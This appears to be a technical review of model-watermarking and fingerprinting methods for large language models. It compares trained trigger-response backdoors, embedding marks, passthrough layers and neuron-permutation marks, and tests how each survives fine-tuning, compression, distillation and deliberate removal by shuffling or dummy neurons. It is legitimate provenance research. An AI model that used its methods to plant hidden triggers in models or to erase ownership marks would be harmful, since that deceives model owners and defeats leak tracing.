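Two safeguards limit side effects during training. After each step, the program replaces the weights with a mixture of one quarter new and three quarters original weights. A quarter of the training data is text that the unmarked model generated. The table gives average scores on six benchmarks for Llama 3.1 8B with 1,024 pairs.

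| Response to an English trigger | Safeguards | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Random | No | 43.5 |
| Random | Yes | 55.8 |
| Perinucleus | No | 58.0 |
| Perinucleus | Yes | 61.1 |

The choice of response made more difference than the safeguards, which also make the pairs easier to erase by fine-tuning. Using both the chosen responses and the safeguards, Nasery and colleagues put 24,576 pairs into the 8-billion-parameter model without a significant drop in its scores. Random responses to English triggers had caused a marked decline beyond 256 pairs. On Gemma, Mistral and the instruction-tuned version of Llama, the method lowered scores by about 5 percent in relative terms, which is small but not negligible.

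Without added instructions, the model with 1,024 pairs gave the right response to 99.2 percent of the triggers. Companies often put their own instructions before a user's prompt, and adding such instructions reduced the rate to 55.1 percent. Training with a variety of such instructions raised it to 98.5 percent.

### Why one model needs thousands of triggers

Perinucleus responses are plausible, so an unrelated model will sometimes give one by chance. If Alice keeps her random choices secret, the probability of this is at most 1/k per trigger, or one in three for k = 3. She can still make a false match unlikely by using many triggers. Nasery and colleagues prove that if she sends M triggers and requires at least m matches, the chance of a false match is at most

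exp(−(2/M)(m − M/k)²).

Suppose she requires 60 percent of the responses to match. With ten triggers, the bound is 24 percent, but with 100 it is less than one in a million. In practice, the risk is lower than the bound, because most unmarked models the team examined gave most of the responses a probability well below 0.1.

Alice can also run out of triggers. She may have to reveal the prompts she used to prove her case, and a company that learns them can block them. Nasery and colleagues therefore assume that each trigger works only once. At 100 triggers per check, 24,576 pairs would last for 245 checks, ignoring any that fine-tuning erases, while the ten triggers of the 2024 method might last for only one.

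To trace a leak, the owner must put different trigger-response pairs in each recipient's copy, which makes collusion possible. If no two copies share a pair, several recipients can run their copies on the same inputs and compare the answers. A trigger produces its secret response in only one copy, so the colluders can return the answer most copies give, or refuse to answer whenever the copies disagree.

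To prevent this, Alice puts each pair from a common pool into each copy with probability p. If the pool has 2,048 pairs and p is 0.243, each copy holds about 498 pairs, and any three copies share about 29. Three colluders can't discover those 29 by comparing answers, because their copies all give the same ones. Alice sends every trigger in the pool and, for each match, gives a point to every recipient whose copy contains that pair. If the colluders refuse to answer whenever their copies disagree, each of them scores about 29, while an innocent recipient scores about seven on average.

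In simulations with 2,048 copies and three colluders, this method almost always identified at least one colluder once the pool had more than 2,048 pairs. That held even for the best strategy the team could derive for the colluders. For a coalition of up to K members among N recipients, a pool whose size grows in proportion to

2^K · K^(K+1) · log(N/δ)

is enough to keep the chance of failure below δ. Adding recipients costs little. Going from two colluders to three multiplies this expression by about 20, and going from three to five multiplies it by nearly 800. Nasery and colleagues expect coalitions to be small because running K models costs K times as much as running one. This is reasonable for colluders who keep their copies separate, but it doesn't apply if they average the weights into a single model.

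### One trained vector for every client

Fine-tuning each copy on its own pairs requires extra training that equivalent copies avoid. *EmbTracker* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) trains a trigger once and then moves it to a different word for each recipient. It is set in federated learning, in which a server sends a model to several clients, each client trains it on private data, and the server combines the updates. Every client holds a working model and could leak it.

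The server picks a trigger word and trains only that word's embedding until the model gives a chosen response when the word appears in a prompt. For Llama 2 7B, this changes 4,096 numbers, less than a millionth of the model. To mark a client's copy, the server uses a hash of the client's digital signature to select another word, gives that word the trained embedding, and restores the first word's original embedding. The model now responds to the client's word because it receives the same embedding as before. If the hash selected a common word, ordinary prompts would set off the response, so the server would have to exclude such words.

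The clients train small added modules and don't change the embeddings, so their training doesn't overwrite the vector. After combining their updates, the server briefly trains the shared modules to keep the response strong. When it finds a suspect model, it tries every client's word in a set of prompts. It names a client if that client's word produces the response at least 90 percent of the time and no other client's word does.

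Zhao and colleagues tested the method with ten clients on Llama 2 7B, on a 7-billion-parameter model that also takes images, and on BERT, an older and much smaller language model. Across 11 datasets, each divided among the clients in two ways, a client's own trigger word produced the response 95.2 to 100 percent of the time. In the results shown for two question-answering datasets, other clients' words produced it less than 10 percent of the time. Accuracy was usually within two percentage points of that of a model trained without a mark, but it fell from 49.7 to 46.3 percent on one set of questions about images.

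The method assumes that clients don't know about the mark and don't collude. If two clients compared their embedding tables, they would find only two rows that differ, one for each client's trigger. A single client could also compare its table with a public copy of the base model.

### Layers that respond to a key

*Task-Agnostic Language Model Watermarking via High Entropy Passthrough Layers* (Masrani, Akbari et al., 2025) combines a trained response with a change to the model's structure. The method inserts extra layers into a finished transformer and trains them to pass ordinary input through unchanged. If the prompt contains a secret key, such as a short string of letters and digits, the layers instead make every next token equally likely, so the model produces gibberish. Most of the original layers stay frozen during training, and the training data includes wrong keys so that the model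 learns to ignore them.

Alice checks for the mark by measuring entropy rather than looking for a particular response. Entropy is the sum of −p log₂ p over all possible next tokens, where p is each token's probability. It is zero when the model is certain of the next token and reaches its maximum, about 15 bits for Llama 2's 32,000 tokens, when all are equally likely. Alice chooses a prompt with a predictable answer, such as a request for the first five prime numbers, and sends it with and without the key. A large rise in entropy with the key indicates the mark. This works through an ordinary interface if it returns token probabilities; otherwise, she has to estimate them from repeated answers.

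The table shows results for GPT-2 (124 million parameters) and Llama 2 7B. A false positive is a wrong key that passes the check. Lower perplexity is better, and the other two benchmark scores are percentages.

| Model | Added layers | Detection | False positives | LAMBADA word prediction | WikiText perplexity | SQuAD completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0 | – | – | 22.5 | 37.3 | 33.8 |
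| GPT-2 | 1 | 99.4% | 0.2% | 23.3 | 45.6 | 32.5 |
| GPT-2 | 3 | 100% | 0.0% | 25.0 | 44.6 | 29.5 |
| GPT-2 | 5 | 100% | 0.0% | 23.5 | 51.8 | 31.4 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0 | – | – | 69.7 | 8.71 | 58.3 |
| Llama 2 7B | 1 | 100% | 1.5% | 66.8 | 9.82 | 48.3 |
| Llama 2 7B | 3 | 100% | 0.6% | 65.4 | 9.83 | 43.0 |
| Llama 2 7B | 5 | 100% | 0.2% | 65.4 | 9.88 | 43.9 |

Detection is nearly perfect, but the watermark reduces performance more than Masrani and colleagues acknowledge. They describe the changes to GPT-2's performance as minimal, yet its score on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, fell from 54.8 to 13.5 percent with five added layers. Llama 2 lost between 10 and 15 points on SQuAD completion. The developer can add more layers to make the watermark harder to remove, but even one layer substantially lowered the score on that test.

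The results for BERT were better. Accuracy on seven classification datasets was about the same as with rival watermarks, even though the models had been fine-tuned on each task after marking. Average detection rates ranged from 95.9 to 97.0 percent, and false positive rates from 2.1 to 5.3 percent. The paper claims detection above 97 percent and false positives below 3 percent, but no single version in its table achieves both.

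### Marks that respond to altered embeddings

A trigger doesn't have to be text. Xu, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *Hufu*, a method later renamed TokenMark, shuffle the coordinates of the token embeddings before they enter the first layer. This uses the same algebra as reordering the coordinates that all layers share. If f(z, θ) is the output of the layers for embeddings z and weights θ, then

f(zS, θ)Sᵀ = f(z, θ_S),

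where S is a permutation matrix and θ_S is a reordered set of weights. Shuffling the input and unshuffling the output therefore has the same effect as running a second model whose weights nobody has stored.

For example, let W = [1, 2; 3, 4], and let S swap the two coordinates. W turns the input (1, 0) into (1, 2). If Alice first swaps the input's coordinates, she gets (0, 1), which W turns into (3, 4), and swapping back gives (4, 3). The matrix [4, 3; 2, 1] gives the same result from the original input.

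In an unmarked transformer, this second model does nothing useful. Xu and colleagues fine-tune the weights so that its output carries a mark, while the output for ordinary input stays close to the original. They also train a small decoder that turns the second model's output into a secret list of 256 numbers. With ordinary input or a wrong permutation, the decoder should produce something unrelated to that list. The permutation, the list and the decoder form the key. Xu and colleagues count about 6 × 10⁹⁷ possible permutations, a conservative figure because it includes only shuffles within the limits of the attention heads.

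The experiments covered BERT, GPT-2 and three image models, all with 12 layers and 768 coordinates. Marking took two to six minutes on one consumer GPU. The check succeeded on every text input for the marked BERT and GPT-2, and on none for the unmarked versions or with a wrong permutation. An unmarked image model passed on up to 8 percent of inputs, well below the 50 percent required for a match. After fine-tuning for each task, the accuracy of marked and unmarked models differed by at most 0.24 points. These results are good, but the models were a small fraction of the size of those in the other recent tests.

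Xu and colleagues say that access through an interface is enough for their check, but the interface must let Alice insert the shuffled vectors after the embedding step and read the vectors that leave the last layer. She can't do this by sending prompts through an ordinary text interface.

*SAME* (Song, Shen and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea of a hidden input from a single response to a whole language. It gives every token a second, private embedding, filled at random with the values −0.5, 0 and 0.5. The model is then fine-tuned on about 51,500 instructions, each presented in both ordinary and private form with the same target answer. The private embeddings stay fixed, so the model has to learn what they mean. Afterwards, it can answer new questions written in the private vocabulary, but no one can write these without the embedding table.

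Alice can check a suspect model for the watermark in two ways. During training, she includes 20 private questions about the watermark, whose answers contain a special token that names it. She later asks the suspect model these questions and looks for the token. She can also ask it any new question in both vocabularies and compare the answers.

Song and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, separately on each of nine datasets and still found the special token in every answer to the prepared questions. Ordinary backdoors did worse on some tasks, but the comparison did not include Perinucleus sampling.

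The evidence from new questions is weaker. The model answered 68.2 percent of private questions correctly on a two-way sentiment test, but only 28.0 percent on MMLU, a four-way multiple-choice exam where guessing would score 25 percent. Even a wrong answer in the right format is informative, since an unmarked model given private input on the sentiment test got nothing right. For longer answers, similarity scores ranged from 81.6 to 93.2 out of 100. These scores are less impressive than they look, because corrupting 500 of the private vocabulary's 4,096 dimensions made the answers largely incoherent but still left a score of 76.1.

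The published comparison makes it hard to judge how much marking reduces ordinary performance. On a news classification task, the marked model scored 95.3 percent and the unmarked one 82.2. Marking is unlikely to have improved the score by 13 points, so probably only the marked model had been fine-tuned on that task. On the sentiment test, the marked model scored 0.3 points lower. Song and colleagues also marked other models, including GPT-OSS 20B, and found more variable results for small and mixture-of-experts models.

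The check requires an interface that accepts embeddings instead of text. A company that offers one could still easily recognize the private vectors, which are about 19 times as long as Qwen's ordinary embeddings. If the company accepts only text, Alice can't use her private vocabulary until she gets the weights.

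## Whether the marks survive fine-tuning, quantization and pruning

Many recipients fine-tune a model for their own task or compress it to run on cheaper hardware, which changes the weights that carry the watermark even if they have no interest in removing it. These changes can gradually overwrite a trained response to a trigger, but they don't require rearranging the model's neurons.

### Why an order outlasts training

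Training repeatedly changes each weight by a small amount that lowers the model's error. The gradient, which gives the size and direction of these changes, follows the neurons when someone reorders them. If G(W) is the gradient for a weight matrix W, and Π reorders the columns while the other matrices change to match, then

G(WΠ) = G(W)Π.

Each neuron therefore gets the same update regardless of its position. Apart from rounding and random choices during training, fine-tuning a reordered copy gives the same result as fine-tuning the original and then reordering it. This holds when the training objective depends only on the model's outputs and the optimizer treats every weight separately, as Adam and other common optimizers do.

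Whether the mark survives therefore depends on whether Alice can still recognize the columns, not on which order she chose. Luan and colleagues proved that she will read the exact order if the two closest original columns are more than twice as far apart as any column has moved.

Suppose neuron A has the column (1, 2) and neuron B has (5, 2). The columns are 4 apart, so the guarantee holds as long as each moves by less than 2. The table shows three possible results of training.

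| New A | New B | Largest move | Condition | Total distance, right order | Total distance, swapped | Alice reads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 2) | (5, 3) | 1 | Holds | 2 | 7.1 | A, B |
| (1, 5) | (5, 5) | 3 | Fails | 6 | 10 | A, B |
| (4, 2) | (2, 2) | 3 | Fails | 6 | 2 | B, A |

When both columns move sideways by 3, the condition fails but Alice still reads the right order. She misreads the order only when the columns move past each other. A column ends up nearer to a wrong original only if it moves more than half the distance in that original's direction. In a matrix with 4,096 rows, a random change of length r typically moves a column r/64 in any given direction. This helps explain why Fernandez and colleagues could still read 99.6 percent of the permutation bytes after adding random noise far larger than the weights themselves.

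Two unrelated columns of length L are nearly perpendicular, so they are about 1.4L apart. A typical column can change by half that distance, or about 70 percent of its length, before the guarantee no longer holds. Ordinary modified versions of a model seem to stay well within this limit. Zeng and colleagues measured a similarity of 0.995 between the weights of LLaMA-7B and Chinese-Alpaca, which corresponds to a change of about 10 percent.

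But these are averages, and the condition depends on the closest pair of columns and the column that moved most. Training doesn't enforce that condition, and a column can move any distance if the learning rate is high or the run is long.

A few misread columns hardly change the result when Fernandez and colleagues read an order, because they compare whole matrices with 256 candidates. In the scheme by Luan and colleagues, a single swapped pair changes the permutation's number and usually makes the whole slot unreadable, which is one reason they need an error-correcting code.

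The symmetry argument doesn't cover scalings. Adam changes large and small weights by similar amounts, so a weight that Alice has shrunk tenfold moves ten times as far relative to its size. Evidence that scaling marks survive fine-tuning therefore has to come from experiments.

### Fine-tuning reordered copies

Fernandez and colleagues found that fine-tuning did not harm any of the three types of mark. They used the recipe for Stanford's Alpaca, which updates all the weights in three passes over 52,000 instructions. They fine-tuned only one copy of LLaMA 7B, whereas their other tests averaged results from 100 marked copies. Using a single copy is less of a weakness than it seems for permutations, because other identifiers would have fared the same. Different datasets and longer runs would have been more informative.

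Luan and colleagues tested six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. They trained rank-12 LoRA matrices on between 1 million and 100 million tokens of Wikipedia text and merged them into the weights. The six models together have 350 slots. All of them were intact after 50 million tokens, and only one was wrong after 100 million. This slot was in Llama 3.1 8B according to the paper's text, but in Llama 3.2 1B according to its table of results. Either model's code can correct far more than one wrong slot.

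The longest runs also ruined the models. The table shows accuracy on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test with four options per question, where guessing would score 25 percent.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | 5 million tokens | 10 million tokens | 100 million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 53.6 | 52.2 | 37.0 | 25.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 61.3 | 61.0 | 37.3 | 25.3 |
| Llama 2 7B | 61.7 | 60.5 | 59.6 | 27.6 |
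| Llama 3.1 8B | 65.6 | 64.8 | 27.7 | 25.6 |

The dataset, WikiText-2, has only about two million words, so the longest run repeated the same text dozens of times. Luan and colleagues attribute the decline to overfitting. Under this kind of training, the order survived longer than the model remained useful. That is encouraging for Alice, but a thief with good data and a well-chosen learning rate could train for much longer and still have a working model. We can't tell from these runs how far that model's columns would move.

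### Quantization and pruning

Fernandez and colleagues used a crude quantization that rounds each weight to one of a few values, spaced evenly between the smallest and largest weights. With 3 bits there are only eight values, and a few extreme weights can stretch the range so far that most of the other weights round to the same one or two values. Even so, they read the permutations perfectly from the full matrices, and with all three types of rewriting combined, they read 99.4 percent of the bytes correctly.

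The 72 percent of bytes read correctly from the 100-row sample is also more than enough to trace a leak. That is about 46 of 64 bytes, while a randomly chosen identifier has only about 2 chances in 10 billion of matching eight or more.

Luan and colleagues used more realistic compression. They quantized the six models to 8, 4, 3 and 2 bits. For the lower three settings they used GPTQ, which rounds weights in small groups and adjusts the remaining weights to make up for the errors. They also pruned 50 and 70 percent of the weights with SparseGPT and Wanda, which use sample text to identify the weights that matter least. None of these tests damaged any slots.

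A rough calculation suggests why pruning is so harmless. If a column's weights follow a bell curve, the smallest half account for only 7 percent of its squared length, so setting them to zero moves the column by about 27 percent of its length. Removing the smallest 70 percent of the weights moves it by 47 percent, and the change doesn't reach the 70 percent limit until about 88 percent of the weights are gone.

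The embedding mark by Guo and colleagues depends on equations between exact values, so it has less room for error. But it survived quantization to 8 bits in every case and to 4 bits in all but one, the multi-user version of Gemma 2B, where the detection rate fell to 84 percent. Detection stayed close to 100 percent when they pruned a tenth of each model. It declined with heavier pruning, but they consider this irrelevant because the model's accuracy drops sharply once more than 30 percent is pruned. That argument applies to their own pruning method, but SparseGPT and Wanda can remove half the weights of a large model and leave it usable, so a test with one of these would be more convincing.

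Compression affects a backdoor watermark differently, because Alice reads it from the outputs. GPTQ, SparseGPT and Wanda are designed to preserve a layer's outputs on a sample of ordinary text. The sample doesn't contain Alice's triggers, so these methods don't specifically preserve her responses. A response with a probability of 0.9 should easily withstand small errors, but one at 0.41 could fall below an alternative at 0.39. The persistence rates that Nasery and colleagues report for their triggers measure survival after fine-tuning, so they don't show how many responses have such close alternatives. The closest evidence is from *SEAL*, whose black-box check made few errors after quantization to 8 bits, but its mark is a pattern in token scores, not a trained answer to a trigger.

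### Fine-tuning a mark made of equations

Guo and colleagues fine-tuned marked copies of Gemma 2B, Phi-3 and Llama 3 8B on 10,000, 50,000 or 100,000 examples, with five passes over the data. They tested single-user and multi-user marks with 10 or 20 solved values per row, for a total of 36 fine-tuned copies. For each copy, they counted how many of the 50 marked rows still ranked in the lowest 20 percent compared with random permutations.

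After 100,000 examples, this share ranged from 76 to 100 percent for Llama 3 and from 76 to 82 percent for Gemma. The lowest share overall was 64 percent, or 32 rows, for one multi-user version of Gemma, so every copy passed a threshold of 30 rows.

Guo and colleagues instead highlight a success rate of 99.96 percent, which they calculated rather than observed. They assumed that each row independently has an 80 percent chance of a low rank, and calculated the chance that at least 30 of 50 rows would pass. With the 64 percent they measured in the worst case, the same formula gives a success rate of about 77 percent. For Gemma, they assumed 70 percent and lowered the threshold to 28 rows. This gives a success rate of 98.77 percent but raises the chance of a false match among 100,000 users from 0.007 percent to 0.2 percent.

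The assumption that rows fail independently is as doubtful as it was for false matches, because many rows could fail together if training changes the shared matrix A substantially.

Some of the published figures need checking. In two of the Gemma tests, every row ranks in the lowest 1 percent but only 94 or 88 percent of rows rank in the lowest 10 percent, which is impossible. In another series, the share of rows in the lowest 20 percent rises from 64 to 82 percent with more training, so the choice of dataset or chance may have mattered as much as the number of examples.

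### Fine-tuning trained responses

Nasery and colleagues ran the test most similar to the 2023 test of equivalent copies. They also fine-tuned on the Alpaca data, but with two passes instead of three and half the learning rate. Their main model was Llama 3.1 8B. They counted a trigger as surviving if its secret response was still the most likely next token.

Of 1,024 Perinucleus triggers, 77 percent survived when the model was marked with the two safeguards that protect its ordinary performance. Without the safeguards, 97.1 percent survived. The older combination of English triggers and random responses had much lower survival rates, 8.9 percent with the safeguards and 39.8 percent without them. The table compares these results with those for weight marks in models of similar size.

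| Mark | Test | Model | Further training | What survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permutations, scalings, rotations | Fernandez and colleagues | LLaMA 7B | 52,000 examples, 3 passes | All bytes |
| Permutations with error correction | Luan and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | LoRA, 100 million tokens | At least 64 of 65 slots |
| Equations in embeddings | Guo and colleagues | Llama 3 8B | 100,000 examples, 5 passes | 38 to 50 of 50 rows |
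| Perinucleus triggers | Nasery and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | 52,000 examples, 2 passes | 77% of 1,024 |
| English triggers, random responses | Nasery and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | 52,000 examples, 2 passes | 8.9% of 1,024 |

The order of the weights survives better, but a partly erased backdoor can still identify a model. About 790 Perinucleus triggers remained, many more than a single check needs. Even the 8.9 percent could be enough, because an unmarked model almost never gives the random response assigned to a trigger. If Alice sent 100 triggers and got nine of the assigned responses, she could be confident that the model was hers.

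Perinucleus responses are more plausible, so Alice needs a larger share of them to match. This becomes a problem when the developer inserts many triggers. With 8,192 triggers, a little over 60 percent survived, so a check that requires 60 percent would often fail. Alice could require only half to match and send 300 triggers. By the bound given earlier, the chance of a false match would then be less than one in ten million.

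A trigger stops working when another token becomes more likely than the secret response. Fine-tuning data doesn't contain the trigger, so nothing in the training objective keeps the response most likely, while updates for other prompts change the weights that produce it. Nasery and colleagues found that the average probability of the secret responses falls as a developer adds more of them, which leaves more of them only slightly more likely than the best alternative. They also found that triggers made of random tokens last longer than English ones, and suggest that ordinary training has little effect on the model's behavior for such unusual inputs.

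Training can overwrite a backdoor's response just by changing which of two tokens scores higher. A watermark stored in the order of neurons is harder to overwrite, because training would have to make a neuron's thousands of weights resemble those of another particular neuron. No training objective rewards that change, since reordering the neurons would not make the model better at its task.

Song and colleagues also argue that fine-tuning can gradually overwrite trigger responses, but their comparison with older backdoors doesn't test this. They inserted each older mark using data from the same task they then measured it on. Low rates, such as 47.5 percent for one method on a set of harmful requests, therefore show that the mark was weak from the start, not that later training erased it.

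They tested their own mark, the private vocabulary, by fine-tuning one marked copy of Qwen3-8B on four tasks in succession. The answers to private questions showed no substantial cumulative decline. When they raised the learning rate to 0.01, both the private and the ordinary answers got much worse. This suggests that the private and ordinary vocabularies rely on many of the same computations in the model, so training that preserves the model's abilities tends to preserve the mark.

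### Longer training and reinforcement learning

The three studies of weight marks didn't test several common changes to a model, including continued pretraining, in which a developer trains a finished model on a large amount of new text. The mathematics model Llemma descends from LLaMA 2 through further training on hundreds of billions of tokens, thousands of times more than in the longest test by Luan and colleagues. Llemma's weights are farther from LLaMA 2's than an unrelated model's are, by the distances quoted earlier from *Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*.

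The column-distance guarantee covers changes only up to about half the distance between unrelated columns, and a change of this size is well beyond that. Alice might still be able to read the order, since the condition is stricter than necessary, but only a test on such a model would show whether she can.

Reinforcement learning trains a model on scores for its own answers. These scores depend only on the model's outputs, so the symmetry argument applies too, and the mark's survival again depends on how far the columns move. For trained marks, Song and colleagues tested a related method, direct preference optimization, which trains a model to favor the better of two given answers. Neither the ordinary nor the private answers changed much.

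### Merging and removing layers

Merging averages the weights of two or more models to combine their abilities. Luan and colleagues did not test merging, but they expect it to disrupt the order. They cite earlier work in which merging defeated other ways of marking models.

Whether the mark survives merging depends on which models the recipient merges. If both descend from the same marked copy, their neurons are in the same order, and averaging should preserve that order. If the other model uses a different order, averaging combines unrelated neurons. Suppose the recipient gives the marked copy a weight of 0.7, and its neuron A lines up with neuron B of the other model. The merged column is 0.7A + 0.3B, which is still closer to A, so Alice may be able to read the mark. However, the merged model will probably work badly, because its neurons no longer compute what they did in either original.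 For a useful result, the recipient would first have to put both models in the same order, which could erase the mark.

Removing whole layers should do less harm to a mark with error correction. If someone deletes eight of the 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B, 49 of its 65 slots remain, and one slot is enough to recover the identifier. Alice would have to work out which layers are missing, for example by matching each remaining layer to the most similar original layer.

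Deleting individual neurons in every layer is a bigger problem, because the published decoder needs a complete permutation to recover the number. Alice would lose all 32 neuron slots, though those for attention heads and shared coordinates would survive. She could still compare the order of the remaining neurons with the order she gave each recipient, leaving out the missing ones. Luan and colleagues mention this kind of pruning, but both methods they tested only set individual weights to zero.

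### Distillation

Distillation trains a new model, the student, to imitate the outputs of an existing one, the teacher. It can't transfer an order. All of Alice's equivalent copies give the same answers, apart from rare differences due to rounding, so the student's training data would be practically the same whichever copy the thief used. The student also has its own weights, and often a different size or architecture, so Alice has no original columns to match them with. A mark in the embeddings doesn't transfer either, because nothing makes the student's embeddings satisfy Alice's equations.

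A backdoor could pass to a student model if the training data included the triggers and their responses, but a thief who doesn't know the triggers is unlikely to include them. Song and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter student on ordinary answers from their marked model. In the two examples they published, the student either repeated a line of code endlessly or gave no answer when asked private questions.

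Watermarks in generated text are better suited to detecting distillation, because the student model learns from that text. Nasery and colleagues cite studies in which such a watermark passed from teacher to student and made the copying detectable.

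## Whether someone who knows the method can remove the mark

Fine-tuning and compression rarely disturb the order of a model's neurons, but a recipient who wants to hide a leak can change that order directly. The rewriting that marks the model doesn't reduce its quality, so the recipient can rewrite his copy in the same way before leaking it without making it worse. Fernandez and colleagues raise this objection to their own method. They conclude that most of their marks are very robust to ordinary changes but not to a malicious user who knows the method.

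They add that Bob can't disguise the model itself. Alice can still establish that the copy is unauthorized by matching the leaked weights with her own or using a lineage test. But she added the mark only to learn who leaked the copy, and Bob's rearrangement destroys that information.

### Why the loss is complete

Suppose Alice gave the neurons in a recipient's layer the order π, and Bob then applies a permutation σ, chosen uniformly at random from all n! orders of the n neurons. Exactly one σ leads from π to each possible final order, so every final order has probability 1/n!, whatever π was. The leaked order therefore contains no information about the recipient. A one-time pad hides a message in the same way, by combining it with a random key as long as the message. Alice cannot recover anything from a slot that Bob has shuffled like this, even with a better reading method.

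Alice's closest-match search would return only random answers. If she requires at least 20 of the 64 four-bit chunks to match, she will almost certainly get no name rather than a wrong one, because the chance that a given recipient's identifier matches that many is about one in a billion. She would also know that someone had rearranged the model, because fine-tuning doesn't reorder neurons. That suggests a deliberate attempt to hide something, but it doesn't show who did it.

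Fernandez and colleagues recommend combining several types of rewriting in one copy. If Bob only shuffles the neurons, Alice can still read the scalings and the query-key rotations. The combination helps against an attacker who knows only part of the method, but they acknowledge that one who identifies every type can overwrite them all. Alice could also use rewritings not in the 2023 catalogue, such as invertible matrices between values and outputs, but these would protect her only until Bob learned about them.

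### The attacks of 2023

Researchers used function-preserving rewritings to attack watermarks before Fernandez and colleagues used them to mark transformers. Two 2023 papers by overlapping teams attacked white-box watermarks this way. According to Luan and colleagues, the one by Pan and others shuffles and rescales the neurons of convolutional networks. *Rethinking White-Box Watermarks on Deep Learning Models under Neural Structural Obfuscation*, by Yan, Pan and colleagues, adds "dummy" neurons that leave the network's output unchanged. Some have zero weights, some come in groups whose contributions cancel, and some take over part of the work of an existing neuron.

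Yan and colleagues tested nine published schemes, including the one by Uchida and colleagues. After the attack, verification did no better than chance on any of them, while the networks worked as well as before. The attacker needed no training, no data and no knowledge of the watermark. Earlier attacks all had drawbacks. Heavy pruning harms accuracy, fine-tuning and distillation take computation and usually data, and writing a new mark over the old one requires knowing how the scheme works.

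The attack keeps the marked weights in the network but moves them from the positions where the owner checks for the mark. In the 2017 scheme, the owner multiplies a list of weights by a secret key and takes the sign of the sum. With the key (2, −1, 1) and the weights (3, 1, −2), the sum is 6 − 1 − 2 = 3, so the bit is 1. If the same weights appear in the order (−2, 3, 1), the sum is −4 − 3 + 1 = −6 and the bit is 0. Adding neurons also shifts the positions of the existing ones and makes the list too long for the key.

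Yan and colleagues also tried a defense that looks for dummy neurons and deletes them. It restored the watermark only when the defender had the original watermarked model for comparison. Alice always has her original, so dummy neurons threaten her less than plain reordering does. The real neurons are still in the file, so she can match each one with her own and ignore the extras. Luan and colleagues' decoder expects equal numbers of columns, but the assignment problem can also be solved when one side has more.

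### Restoring a standard layout

Jiang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Neural Structural Obfuscation Can't Kill White-Box Watermarks for Good!*, present CANON, a defense that undoes the attack without the original model. To keep the network's output unchanged, an attacker who adds a channel, the convolutional counterpart of a neuron, must adjust every later layer that takes it as input. The additions therefore leave a consistent pattern across the whole network, which CANON relies on.

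CANON runs the suspect network on a set of test inputs and records how strongly each channel responds. Suppose three channels respond to four inputs with (2, 0, 4, 6), (1, 0, 2, 3) and (0, 5, 1, 0). The first two channels are active for the same inputs, and the second's response is always half the first's, so CANON treats them as duplicates. It then adds up their effects on each later layer. If the effects cancel in every layer, it deletes both channels. Otherwise, it merges them into one and adjusts every layer that takes the merged channel as input.

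Jiang and colleagues tested nine watermarking schemes on four convolutional networks, with attacks that mixed several kinds of dummy channels, and they report that every recovery succeeded. The networks, ResNet-18, EfficientNet, InceptionV3 and DenseNet, join their layers in different ways. Jiang and colleagues chose MNIST, a simple set of handwritten digits, as the training data for all four to isolate the effect of the network's structure and to make testing so many combinations practical.

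They define success at two levels. The strict test compares the recovered weights with a clean copy, ignoring differences in channel order and, optionally, in positive scale. If a network fails that test, or no clean copy is available, it can still pass by regaining a set share of the similarity score lost in the attack. A recovery can therefore count as successful without restoring every bit.

The question remains open for transformers. CANON doesn't carry its corrections through attention or layer normalization because these operations mix channels, and a transformer normalizes the shared coordinates before every block. CANON could probably still correct the hidden neurons inside a simple feed-forward block, where only an activation function separates the two matrices.

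A tool that restores a standard layout would not help an equivalent-copy watermark, even if it handled transformers. It recovers marks stored in the values of the weights, like the one from 2017, but Alice's mark is the layout, and all her copies have the same standard layout. The strict test in CANON ignores the order of channels, which is where she would have put the identifier. A leaker could use such a tool to erase her mark.

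### Testing the error-correcting scheme

Luan and colleagues added an error-correcting code to the order of the weights partly to stop deliberate removal. They assume that the attacker may know the scheme but has neither Alice's secrets nor the original model. In experiments on two Llama 3.2 models, they ran what they call removal trials, which shuffled randomly chosen slots, and forgery trials, which shuffled every slot. They ran each kind two million times per model.

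| Trial | Model | Slots shuffled | Right identifier recovered | Wrong identifier returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removal | Llama 3.2 1B | 32 of 33 | Always | Never |
| Removal | Llama 3.2 3B | 54 of 57 | Always | Never |
| Forgery | Llama 3.2 1B | 33 of 33 | Never | Never |
| Forgery | Llama 3.2 3B | 57 of 57 | Never | Never |

(The appendix gives 56 shuffled slots for the removal trials on the larger model. The code needs three intact slots there, so 54 must be the right number.)

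Luan and colleagues report that no removal or forgery attack succeeded. But all four million forgery trials erased the identifier, so they were also successful removals. In the trials labeled as removal, the attacker stopped at the most damage the code can repair. Alice is then certain to recover the identifier if she recognizes every shuffled slot, so these trials tested only whether she would recognize them.

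The smaller model had 32 damaged slots in these trials, the most the code can handle. If one of them went unrecognized, it would count double and bring the total to 33, causing a failure. At the earlier rate of one miss per 265 million random shuffles of attention heads, the roughly 31 million such shuffles in two million trials should have caused only about 0.1 failures. The absence of failures agrees with the theory, but it is weak evidence about an attacker who has no reason to leave the last slot alone.

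Luan and colleagues concede that a determined attacker can remove the mark by shuffling enough slots. They argue that this is harder in larger models, which have more slots, but the additional work is small. They wrote marks into all 85 slots of the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 in 16.1 seconds, and shuffling those slots again should take about as long.

The code is more useful against partial damage. It protects the identifier if Bob knows about the neurons but not the attention heads, or deletes some of the layers. It also makes a false accusation unlikely. For Llama 3.2 1B, one intact slot is enough to name a recipient, so a shuffled slot that looked valid could name the wrong one. That didn't happen in any of the 66 million shuffled slots in the forgery trials on that model, and Alice could reduce the risk further by requiring several slots to agree.

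Mathematicians have known since 1992 how to recover the secret settings of some Reed–Solomon codes, which could help an attacker forge an identifier. To protect against this, Luan and colleagues recommend a large set of symbols and further randomization. The attacker would also first have to read the symbols in a marked copy, which requires the original order of the weights.

### Which rewritings each method withstands

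The error-correcting scheme's formal guarantee covers positive scalings of the normalization gains, not all rewritings that preserve the model's function. The scheme also withstands matrices inserted between queries and keys, because it reads the order of the heads from the value weights. Luan and colleagues applied both rewritings to every layer of six models, scaling the gains by factors from 0.1 to 10. They repeated the test ten times for each slot and read every order correctly.

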